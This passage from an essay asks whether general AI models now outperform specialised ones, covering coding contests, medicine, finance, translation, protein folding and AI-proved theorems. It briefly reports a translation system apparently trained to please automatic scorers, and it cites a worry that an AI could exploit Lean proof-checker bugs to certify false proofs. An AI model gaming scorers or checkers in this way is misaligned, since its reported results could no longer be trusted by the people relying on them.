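| Nemotron-3-Ultra (uses 55 billion parameters at a time) | 45.5% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which wrote the solutions | 55.3% | |
| GLM-5.2, another general model | 66.0% | |

Tuning raised the small model's score by 26.8 points, putting it above the untuned large model, which uses about 18 times as many parameters for each piece of text. The large model gained only 5.2 points, though it also received less training. Both still scored below GLM-5.2, which the team had not tuned. When the team tuned the large model on GLM-5.2's solutions instead of DeepSeek's, its score rose to 59.4%, which was still below GLM-5.2's own score.

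The biggest gain for the large model came from the harness. In each of five rounds, the model wrote up to 200 programs, the harness submitted ten dissimilar ones, and the model received their scores before trying again. This raised its IOI 2025 score from 304 points to 502. An adapted version attempted the IOI 2026 problems during the contest and scored 535.4 points, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The run was unofficial and unsupervised and used up to 760 of NVIDIA's fastest chips.

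It is hard to say how much of that victory came from specialisation. The harness contains no knowledge of algorithms, so a similar one could be useful wherever a computer can score an answer. Five later runs with the standard harness averaged 521.7 points, ranging from 495.0 to 545.8, so the changes made for 2026 seem to have mattered little. Ficek and colleagues report no 2026 result for an untuned general model with the same harness, so we can't tell whether one would also have beaten the contestants.

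### Medicine

In May 2023, Google reported that Med-PaLM 2, a general model it had trained further on medical questions, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In November, researchers at Microsoft got 90.2% from GPT-4 without further medical training. For each exam question, they found similar practice questions and showed them to GPT-4 along with reasoning GPT-4 had written for them. They asked the exam question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and took the most common answer. They used the same procedure for exams in law, accounting and other subjects.

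This showed that a well-prompted general model could catch up with one trained for medicine. But Google and Microsoft started from different base models, so the comparison didn't show whether Google's medical training had helped.

Daniel Jeong and colleagues compared publicly available medical models with the general models they were adapted from in two related 2024 papers, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* and *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. They chose the best prompt for each model separately and counted only statistically significant differences. When the prompts included three worked examples, the medical language models beat their base models in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and lost in 38.2%. Medical models that also read images did not consistently beat their base models either. Many more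 of the medical models appeared to have improved when the researchers optimised the prompt only for the medical model or ignored statistical uncertainty, which may explain some earlier claims that medical training helps.

Developers seem to have become better at medical training since then. *Medmarks* (2026) compared six recent medical models with general ones and found gains on most data sets, but the lead over newer general models was small. One medical model narrowly lost to a more recent general model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, on one part of the benchmark, with a mean win rate of 0.552 against 0.559, but beat it on open-ended tasks by 0.476 to 0.413.

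The largest general models still tend to do best on tests that guard against leaked questions. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), which covers 38 models, GPT-5.2 came first with 39.2%. Baichuan M3, a medical model, scored 25.6%, but it still beat one general model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 18.3%. General models also came first in *LiveClin* (2026), where o3 and GPT-5 did slightly better than attending physicians on 100 cases but worse than chief physicians. *PsychiatryBench* (2025) found that general models did much better than the strongest medical models on psychiatric questions.

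Two comparisons of finished products gave opposite results, possibly because their questions came from different sources. OpenEvidence is a specialised tool that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. An earlier study found that general tools did better than OpenEvidence and similar products. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) found the opposite when practising US physicians compared answers in their own specialties without knowing which tool had written them. The earlier study took its questions from an organisation's ChatGPT users, while the new one took them from OpenEvidence users. People may learn to ask a tool the kind of question it answers well, which would favour the general tools in the earlier study and OpenEvidence in the new one.

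### Teaching a model from a map of medicine

A Princeton team made a stronger case for specialisation in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (Dedhia, Kansal and Jha, 2025). They argue that general text gives a model surface knowledge of a field, while expertise means combining the field's basic facts. They started with a knowledge graph, a large network of concepts and the relationships between them, such as "aspirin may treat heart attacks". Medical experts had compiled the graph's sources.

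A program picks a starting concept, favouring those it has used least, and follows a random path through the graph. One path goes from diabetes to kidney disease, which diabetes makes more likely, and on to anaemia, which kidney disease can cause. A general language model turns the path into a multiple-choice question about an imaginary patient. The question mentions some concepts on the path, and whoever answers it has to work out the others. Longer paths give harder questions. Another model writes out the reasoning, and two more check it.

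Dedhia and colleagues trained QwQ-32B, a mid-sized general reasoning model, on 24,000 of these tasks. The resulting model, QwQ-Med-3, beat leading open and commercial models in all 15 disease categories of ICD-Bench, and by the most on the hardest questions.

The weakness of this result is the benchmark. The researchers built ICD-Bench from the same graph as the training tasks, using paths that weren't in those tasks. QwQ-Med-3 had therefore been trained on thousands of questions of the same type about the same graph, and the models it was compared with had not. It also did better than its base model, QwQ-32B, on medical exams written by other people. This is better evidence that it had learned some medicine, but it doesn't show that QwQ-Med-3 is better than the best general models.

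Like Cyc, the graph depends on people writing down facts one at a time, but the Princeton team used these facts to generate practice for a model that could already read and reason. The method could work in any field with a reliable knowledge graph, but somebody has to build the graph first. Medicine is unusual in having had one for years.

### Finance

BloombergGPT is the clearest example of how scale can outweigh specialisation. In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg presented this language model, which had 50 billion parameters and was trained from scratch. About half of the training text came from Bloomberg's own archive of financial documents, which no competitor had. The archive helped, since BloombergGPT did better on financial tasks than general models trained with roughly similar resources.

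In 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks before Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model built for finance. When Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared the two later that year, GPT-4 correctly answered about 76% of a set of questions about figures in company reports, while BloombergGPT got about 43% right. GPT-4 was also better at judging whether financial news was positive or negative. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people, companies and places in financial contracts.

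OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but outsiders estimate that it was about a hundred times BloombergGPT's. The comparison therefore shows that, at least for these tasks, a large private archive helped less than a hundredfold increase in general training, not that financial data is useless.

### Translation

The best evidence comes from translation, because an annual competition, WMT, has people score systems' translations of newly collected texts. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model, was among the best systems for nine of the eleven language pairs. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) found that human translations were in the top group for seven of those pairs.

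The 2025 competition tested 60 systems, and people scored the better ones for 16 language pairs. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, another general model, was in the top group for 14 of them. One of its strongest specialised rivals was Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT, which was the best system for ten pairs among those that followed WMT's restrictions on models and training data. Professional annotators gave these scores out of 100:

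| English into | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Human translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 83.8 | 88.2 | 82.1 |
| Czech | 88.7 | 87.1 | 84.5 |
| Russian | 83.4 | 80.2 | 70.5 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 63.2 | 87.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 60.6 | 3.2 | 78.5 |
| Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 1.7 | 92.6 |

The specialised system was ahead of Gemini in Chinese and close behind it in Czech and Russian. It did much worse in Icelandic, and its translations into Egyptian Arabic and Bhojpuri were nearly worthless. Translation systems often produced standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and the annotators penalised this heavily. Gemini's broader training gave it reasonable results even in languages that a specialised team may have done little to prepare for.

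Automatic scoring programs had ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first for every language pair except the one involving Bhojpuri. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that this is because Tencent used similar programs to reward the system during training. That would have taught it to score well, which is not quite the same as translating well. Anyone who relies on automatic scores therefore has to ask whether the scoring method or the test questions were used in training.

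This is a reason to be cautious about the 2026 results, most of which come from automatic judges. The new test is also much harder. According to *North Small Translate* (2026), a report by the AI company Cohere, the best systems had mostly solved an older test based on WMT's 2024 texts. WMT (2026) again planned to use human judges for the 2026 competition. In the meantime, *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a language model to rank the entries, and systems called Wayfinder, Lumen and GPT-5.5 came near the top for most languages. The paper describes all three as general-purpose, but Lumen is presumably the system in *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026), a general model with 14 billion parameters that its developers trained for translation. If so, a small specialist ranked near the top alongside a much larger general model.

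*Hy-MT3* (2026), by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reports results for a family of models built for translation. The largest uses only 3 billion parameters at a time. It averaged 88.50 over four sets of translation tests, slightly above Qwen3.8-Max (88.02), the best general model that answered directly. It also beat eight of the fourteen general models that wrote out their reasoning first. The other six scored higher, including GPT-6.1 Sol (92.08) and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (94.09), but such models need far more compute for each translation. The Hunyuan team estimates that Hy-MT3 beats some models that use over 30 times as much compute.

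DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was one of the two judges behind these scores, which may be why it came first. A different judge scored Hy-MT3 at 81.87 and the reasoning models mentioned above within about a point of it. The makers of Hy-MT3 chose the tests and wrote the scoring rules, so an independent evaluation might be less favourable to it.

Hy-MT3's improvement over its predecessor, Hy-MT2, gives some support to the view that AI progress means solving many separate problems. Hy-MT2 officially covered 38 languages. Its largest version scored 63.89 when translating between Chinese and 64 other languages outside that set. Hy-MT3, which was trained on those languages too, scored 91.52. At least for a small model, learning the first 38 languages did not remove the need to train on the others.

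### Protein structure

Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids, and each chain folds into a shape that determines what the protein does. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted these shapes so accurately that it won the field's main competition by a wide margin, with a median score of 92.4 out of 100. Its designers built in a lot of knowledge about proteins. The model compared each protein with related proteins in other species, because two positions that tend to mutate together are often in contact. It also updated its estimate for each pair of positions using each possible third position, since the distances between three positions have to form a triangle. And it handled shapes the same way regardless of their rotation.

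This is the example Goldfeder and colleagues used to argue for specialisation, and it is a strong one. AlphaFold 2's design contained far more knowledge of its field than AlphaGo Zero's. But researchers have since removed much of that knowledge:

- **ESMFold**, from Meta in 2022, did without the comparison with related proteins. Meta had first trained a language model to fill in missing amino acids in millions of sequences, and this had taught it many of the same patterns. ESMFold was much faster than AlphaFold 2. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it averaged 0.68 on the competition's proteins and AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.85.
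- **AlphaFold 3**, from Google DeepMind in 2024, relied less on related proteins and dropped the special treatment of rotation. It used a method from image generation that starts with random positions for the atoms and gradually corrects them. It could also handle DNA and small molecules such as drugs.
- **SimpleFold**, from Apple in 2025, used ordinary transformer blocks, the standard components of language models. It had no triangle updates and no search for related proteins. It came within about 5% of AlphaFold 2 on most measures in one common test, and was further behind on harder proteins.

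The plainer designs came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy on single proteins but did not clearly surpass it. They also benefited from AlphaFold 2's success. Apple trained SimpleFold on about nine million structures, most of which earlier AI systems had predicted, because biologists have determined only a few hundred thousand by experiment. A plain design might have done much worse in 2020, when those predictions did not exist.

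All of these programs are specialists, since none of them can do unrelated tasks such as explaining a lease. The later designs show that a general method with enough data can replace most of the biological knowledge built into AlphaFold 2, but they don't show that a general-purpose system can do the same.

### When specialised training pays

Specialised training is most useful when a task needs something that general models have had little chance to learn, for example because the data is private. Tencent improved Hy-MT3's translations of video games with data from the team behind *Honor of Kings*, one of its biggest games. Game text contains many tags and placeholders, such as one for the player's name, and a broken tag can crash the game. According to *Hy-MT3*, the model did at least as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro on all the main measures.

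General models also have trouble with unusual formats. Hospitals need to match phrases in their records to codes in standard medical vocabularies, some of which have hundreds of thousands of entries. A general model may interpret a phrase correctly and still produce a code that doesn't exist. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found that general models often made such errors and were less accurate than models built for the task.

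A general model can gain the benefit of specialisation later, through extra training. *ReMova* (2026) compared models that translate English into Belarusian, a language with relatively little training text. After moderate extra training, the general model Gemma 4 matched NLLB, which Meta had built only for translation. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialised models often did better on the types of medical image they were trained on, but general models frequently caught up after modest extra training. The specialised models also had trouble with rare types of scan.

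Cost is probably the most durable reason to specialise. A small model that does one job can be much cheaper than a large one that does everything, even when the large one is more accurate. The NVIDIA and Tencent results fit this, since each team's model uses 3 billion parameters at a time and matches much larger models at its task.

### How long a specialist stays ahead

Specialised models have often held a lead in accuracy only briefly. GPT-4 was already available when Bloomberg announced its model. Med-PaLM 2 led on MedQA for about six months, and o1-ioi competed in September 2024, less than four months before OpenAI announced o3. In Tencent's translation tests, the specialised 2025 model Tower-Plus-72B averaged 53.98, while Gemma4-E4B, a much smaller general model from 2026, averaged 59.95. The tests included languages that Tower-Plus was not meant to cover, but it also trailed by 80.29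 to 88.29 on translations between English and the more widely used languages.

These cases all involve text, which is what general models learn from most. Stockfish and AlphaFold, which work with chess positions and protein shapes, have kept their advantage over general systems for years. In both fields, specialists can measure even small improvements. o3 overtook o1-ioi quickly, but it doesn't follow that every specialised program will soon be obsolete.

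Developers can also regain a specialized model's lead by repeating its training on a newer base model. Tencent is on its third generation of Hunyuan translation models, and Ficek and colleagues used largely the same contest problems for their small and large models. Most of what a specialized model can do comes from its base model, so each advance in general models improves specialized ones too. This is hard to reconcile with the 2013 comparison to unrelated theorems.

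People are left with the work specific to the field, and general models are taking over some of that too. For example, Ficek and colleagues tuned their large model for programming contests on 477,642 worked solutions, all written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

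## Can one system now prove many unrelated theorems?

General models have also overtaken specialised systems in mathematics, the field the critic of 2013 used for his comparison. We can therefore test the comparison literally by giving one system a long list of unrelated theorems and counting how many it proves.

The critic's six theorems would be a poor test today, because developers' pretraining data probably include the known proofs. Open problems are a fairer test, because they have no known proof that the model could have read or that a specialist could write out for post-training.

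Someone still has to check that the problems are open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found existing papers that solved them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, explained that "open" on the site only meant he didn't know of a solution.

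### From contest provers to language models

The first systems to do well at proofs were specialists. In 2022 OpenAI trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI reported that the model could solve textbook exercises and school contest problems, including two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students.

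In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 of 42 points, one short of gold. AlphaGeometry 2 could do only geometry. A language model suggested extra points and lines to draw, and a separate program used fixed rules to work out what followed from them. AlphaProof worked on the other problems. It had learned by trying to prove or disprove millions of statements in Lean, a formal language whose software checks proofs, and it was rewarded when a proof passed the check. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for some of them, while contestants get nine hours for all six.

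At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold, with language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose within the contestants' time limit. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) calls its model a "general-purpose reasoning model". OpenAI's researchers said at the time that they had relied on broad advances in reinforcement learning and in letting models think for longer, not on methods designed for the contest. Google DeepMind said it had done some preparation for the contest. It had trained its model on proofs, given it a collection of good solutions to mathematical problems, and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions.

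Progress had been very fast. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Noam Brown of OpenAI recalled that companies still used primary-school word problems as a standard test in 2024. But IMO problems cover only a few topics, and anyone can train a model on decades of past problems, so success on them is weak evidence that a system can work in the many separate fields of modern research.

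### Ten problems that OpenAI did not choose

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians published ten problems from their own research under the name First Proof. They had solved the problems but not yet published the solutions. Each problem came from a different area of mathematics, and at least a couple had been open for years before they solved them. OpenAI thought a university department with the right experts could conceivably solve many of them in a week.

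OpenAI tried all ten with a model that was still in training. The company believes at least five of its proofs are probably correct. It had also been confident about a sixth, but changed its mind after the organisers and other mathematicians commented. The model solved two of the problems when researchers first tried it and at least three more as training continued. One of the researchers said that a main aim of the training was to make the model's reasoning more rigorous. This is modest evidence for the general-method view, since a single course of training seems to have helped with problems from several fields.

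It is weaker evidence of what the model could do alone. Researchers sometimes suggested that the model retry an approach that looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts commented. For some problems, they also picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI admitted that this was not a properly controlled evaluation. Still, mathematicians outside the company chose the problems, which is not true of most of the results that followed.

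### A geometry problem solved with number theory

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better with a finer grid. If neighbouring points are 1/5 apart, each point away from the edge has twelve others at a distance of exactly 1. Four lie along its row and column, and the other eight exist because 3² + 4² = 5². This gives about 6n pairs. Even finer grids with well-chosen spacings give more, but the number of pairs per point grows extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and that the number of pairs is at most n^(1+ε), where ε shrinks to zero as n grows.

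On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this conjecture. The proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a positive number that doesn't shrink as n grows, which contradicts the conjecture. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

Erdős's grids correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The number of points at a given distance depends on how numbers factor in this system. The new proof uses more complicated number systems with more symmetries, and relies on advanced results from algebraic number theory to show that suitable ones exist. Number theorists knew these results well but were surprised that the results had anything to do with points in a plane.

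The critic had expected work on one theorem to help very little with an unrelated one. This proof used tools from one field to settle a famous question in another. A system that has learned from the literature of both fields may find such a connection more easily than a person who knows only one. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a paper explaining it. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to deserving a place in a top journal, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

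### What "general-purpose" means

OpenAI said that the disproof came from a general-purpose model rather than a system trained specifically for mathematics, equipped with a harness for searching through proof strategies, or aimed at this particular problem. The problem came up during an evaluation of the model on a collection of Erdős's problems.

This is the developer's own description. As with o3 and programming, much of the model's reinforcement learning may have been in the field being tested, and OpenAI has not published the training data. "General-purpose" means that AlphaProof's successors are not confined to mathematics, but it leaves open how much work on mathematics went into them.

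### Ten results in August

On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of Astra, which was then its next major model. They include:

- new limits on how densely equal balls can fill space in high dimensions
- a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which settled a central question about infinite groups
- a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns how far an algebraic structure built from a group determines the group
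- a proof that it is hard even to approximate the closest vector problem, which is related to codes meant to resist quantum computers
- the largest possible volume of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only point with whole-number coordinates inside it

Henry Yuen, a quantum computing specialist, found this batch more personal than earlier ones. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), he wrote that he had spent a couple of years as a graduate student on one of the ten problems, and that he cared deeply about the answers to several others.

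The ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total at the prices OpenAI charged for an existing model. Willison (2026) took this to mean $2,000 per problem. More importantly, he noticed that OpenAI didn't say how much it had spent on problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI says the model produced the mathematical arguments. People then worked with the model to turn these arguments into papers, and the model translated each one into Lean.

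### The Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and checking it took another 17.

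This problem is the most famous discussed so far, but its solution is not the best evidence of generality. The Indian Express, citing Scientific American, says that OpenAI used a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars' worth of computing. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* says that OpenAI began this effort only after hearing that its rival Anthropic had already solved at least one Millennium problem. The model may have been the same kind of general model as before, but OpenAI aimed it at one problem and organised many copies to work together. The whole system would hardly count as general-purpose under OpenAI's own description from May.

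The origin of the ideas is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies this. If the mathematicians are right, people did part of the work that OpenAI credits to the model.

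The proof came with a Lean version, but a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that this version does not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) says the problem is unlikely to be fatal, because Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

### 722 manuscripts

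On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the model that had produced the Navier–Stokes proof. They form 372 families of related results, in fields from algebra and geometry to probability and logic. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which the company sells to the public.

Nearly all the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt, according to The Indian Express. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) says the prompt told the model to resolve the problem and present a full solution even if the problem was open. OpenAI apparently did not organise a separate project for each theorem, so this approach is much closer to the critic's imagined algorithm than the Navier–Stokes effort was.

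Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, lists many of the results in theoretical computer science, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes some from other fields. This is a small sample of the claims:

| Field | What the manuscripts claim | Earlier position |
|---|---|---|
| Number theory | The Riemann zeta function, which encodes how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8 | Nobody had excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width |
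| Operator algebras | An answer to the free group factor problem | Open since the 1940s |
| Algorithms | A computer can multiply two n × n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps | About n^2.37 steps |
| Complexity theory | The Unique Games Conjecture is true | Open since 2002 |
| Quantum computing | Quantum circuits of a certain very shallow kind can't determine whether a string has an odd number of ones | Open since 1999 |

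Like Hutter's universal algorithm, the faster way to multiply tables of numbers shows its advantage as the tables grow, and nobody has yet found a case where it is faster in practice.

The claim about the Unique Games Conjecture bears on whether one algorithm can solve many problems. Raghavendra's method for constraint problems gives the best possible guarantee if the conjecture is true and P ≠ NP. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for many years. He quotes her as saying that the release also contains proofs of the main consequences for Max-Cut and all other constraint satisfaction problems that do not rely on the conjecture. If these proofs are correct, no efficient algorithm can improve on Raghavendra's guarantee for these problems unless P = NP.

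Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she thought no one could read it without help from AI. The proof uses an error-correcting code (a way of storing a message so that it survives damage) that she described as completely new and bizarre, which makes it less likely that the model merely combined published steps. Aaronson reported that the proof has a Lean certificate, meaning a computer has checked it, but that no human seemed to have understood it yet.

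Human specialists were also close to an important result. Dor Minzer of MIT had worked on related questions for seven years. When he heard rumours in September that OpenAI had proved the conjecture, he and two doctoral students rushed out a 95-page proof of a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reported on 23 October that experts had not fully confirmed OpenAI's stronger result. Minzer's team had concentrated on a small group of closely related questions, while OpenAI's model had also attempted thousands of others.

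### Checking the proofs

A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting some claims. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of them had a Lean proof.

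At first, 127 of the 372 problems, or about 34%, had Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). By late November, about 42% of the main results had it. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expected most of the work to be correct or repairable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about results without Lean proofs.

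AI results without a Lean certificate do seem to be riskier. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote on 20 November that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a certificate, while several without one had been wrong. But Lean has had bugs that let people prove 0 = 1, and he thought a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such weaknesses to "prove" something false. Lean also checks only the formal statement it receives. People still have to check that this statement matches the paper's claim and answers the question mathematicians care about.

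On 26 October OpenAI said it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies physicists' account of three of the four fundamental forces. Proving this is part of another Millennium problem. A committee of five physicists compared about a million lines of Lean code with the problem and said on 10 November that it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee did not claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page written proof.

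Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI had proved only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the prize problem excludes unless other techniques establish further properties. His objection would stand even if the Lean code were correct. The model may well have proved a difficult theorem, but on Woit's reading it is not the one OpenAI's announcement led people to expect.

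### More theorems, from more than one company

OpenAI announced two other results on 26 October. One is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture concerns how little space a set can take up if it contains a needle pointing in every direction, and mathematicians had settled it only in dimensions up to three. The other is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve SAT with three-part conditions must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The disproof would not show that P = NP, because growth slower than exponential can still be much faster than polynomial. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI published a Lean proof, and two of the people who proposed the hypothesis in 1999 were to help lead an independent check.

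Another example came from Aaronson's own field in November. Aaronson (2026) reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that AI had proved a conjecture he and Andris Ambainis made in 2009. The conjecture rules out very large quantum speed-ups for a certain class of yes-or-no problems on random inputs.

Alpöge announced on 20 November that Anthropic's models had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which suggests that such results don't depend on a special effort by OpenAI alone. The proof, if correct, puts the zeros of the zeta function where Bernhard Riemann suspected in 1859, and does the same for a large family of similar functions. It is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson expected it to stand, though he wasn't certain, and thought mathematicians would probably need years to work out its ideas for themselves.

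A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of the same theorem within hours of each other. The theorem concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is calculated like the determinant but without minus signs. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate determinants quickly even for large tables. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the new proofs establish that no polynomial-time method of the kind covered by the theorem can calculate permanents. This settles VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. Both proofs have Lean certificates. The two proofs suggest that the ability to prove such theorems comes from methods that at least two companies have, although both may also have prepared their models heavily for mathematics.

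### The problems that the model failed to solve

OpenAI has published only its successes. If every October result is correct and each family of results corresponds to one of the 4,000 problems, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. No human mathematician could match that rate on open problems across so many fields, but the model is still far from an algorithm that can solve them all.

A list of the problems the model failed to solve would be more useful for deciding between the piecemeal and general-method views. Suppose the model solved one in five combinatorics problems but only one in fifty topology problems. The published papers would include work from both fields but would not show how uneven the model's ability was. We would also want to know whether OpenAI had prepared the model more thoroughly for combinatorics. Sutherland argued that OpenAI should publish the problems its model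 could not solve, because open science works that way.

It isn't clear who chose all the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. Infobae reports that they suspected the model had posed some of the questions itself. That would be an interesting ability, but a system that picks its own questions can avoid the ones it can't answer, so the critic's test requires somebody else to choose them.

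The training data are another gap. According to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, once OpenAI's models had mastered Olympiad problems, its team tested them on sets of unsolved research problems instead. The October results came from those tests. This suggests that mathematics was a priority for the company, though testing models on open problems doesn't put the answers into their training data. Buckmaster also said that mathematicians who use AI models might unknowingly supply ideas that help the models finish the mathematicians' own work first. OpenAI did not publish its October prompts or name the model, although an independent advisory group had recommended that companies disclose both.

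Mathematics is also unusually well suited to training AI models. A computer can check a formal proof, so developers can reward a model for correct arguments without asking a person to judge each one, much as DeepMind rewarded AlphaGo Zero for winning. The same check lets a model discard its failed attempts before answering. Legal strategies and treatment plans are much harder to check.

### General in which sense?

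The results strongly support the claim that companies now have general systems, at least within mathematics. One model produced new results in number theory, operator algebras and complexity theory without retraining between problems. Some of these results will probably turn out to be wrong, but Lean has checked too many proofs in too many fields for errors to explain them all.

These results also support a general method, though less directly. Proving another theorem now seems to take one prompt and a few hours of computing, whereas the critic expected each theorem to need separate work. We again don't know how much labour went into training, which might have included separate preparation for every branch of mathematics. However, the unit-distance proof and the strange new code in the Unique Games paper suggest that the models can combine or invent techniques for a problem, not just apply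 prepared solutions.

The evidence for a general learner is much weaker. Number theory and geometry are different fields, but the model had the same kind of task in both, finding a proof, and its developers had evidently trained it for that. To show that it is a general learner, the model would have to master a kind of task they had not prepared it for.

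## Does skill learned on some tasks carry over to others?

The critic of 2013 thought that work on one hard problem helps only a little with the next. Researchers can test this claim in AI systems by measuring transfer. They train a copy of a model on task A, then compare it with the original on task B, which was not in the training. If the copy does worse, the transfer was negative.

When training on one task improves performance on another, the gain is easier to judge next to the gain from training on the second task directly. If a term of Spanish lessons raises a student's Italian mark by 10 points and a term of Italian raises it by 40, a quarter of the benefit carries over. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for such a comparison between mathematics and programming. The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained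 model with 14 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. One copy learned from about 20,000 worked solutions to maths problems, and the other from about the same number of worked solutions to programming problems.

| Extra training | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% |
| Maths only | 66.0% | 55.1% |
| Programming only | 60.3% | 66.9% |

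The maths training raised the programming score by 17.6 points, 60% of the gain from the programming training. The programming training raised the maths score by 89% as much as the maths training did. Both effects are sizeable, though the comparison is imperfect because the two sets of solutions came from different collections.

The model's pretraining data probably included a lot of mathematics and code, so the extra training may mainly have taught it a way of working that let it use what it had already learned. Ren and colleagues have good evidence for this. They trained another copy of the model only on Countdown, a game where the player combines a few given numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing to reach a target. The worked solutions involve trying a combination, seeing that it fails, and going back to try another. After this training, the copy's score on GPQA-Diamond,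 a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 44.1% to 53.0%, and its programming score rose by 6.3 points. Countdown doesn't teach science or programming, so the gains presumably came from the habit of trying, checking and backing up.

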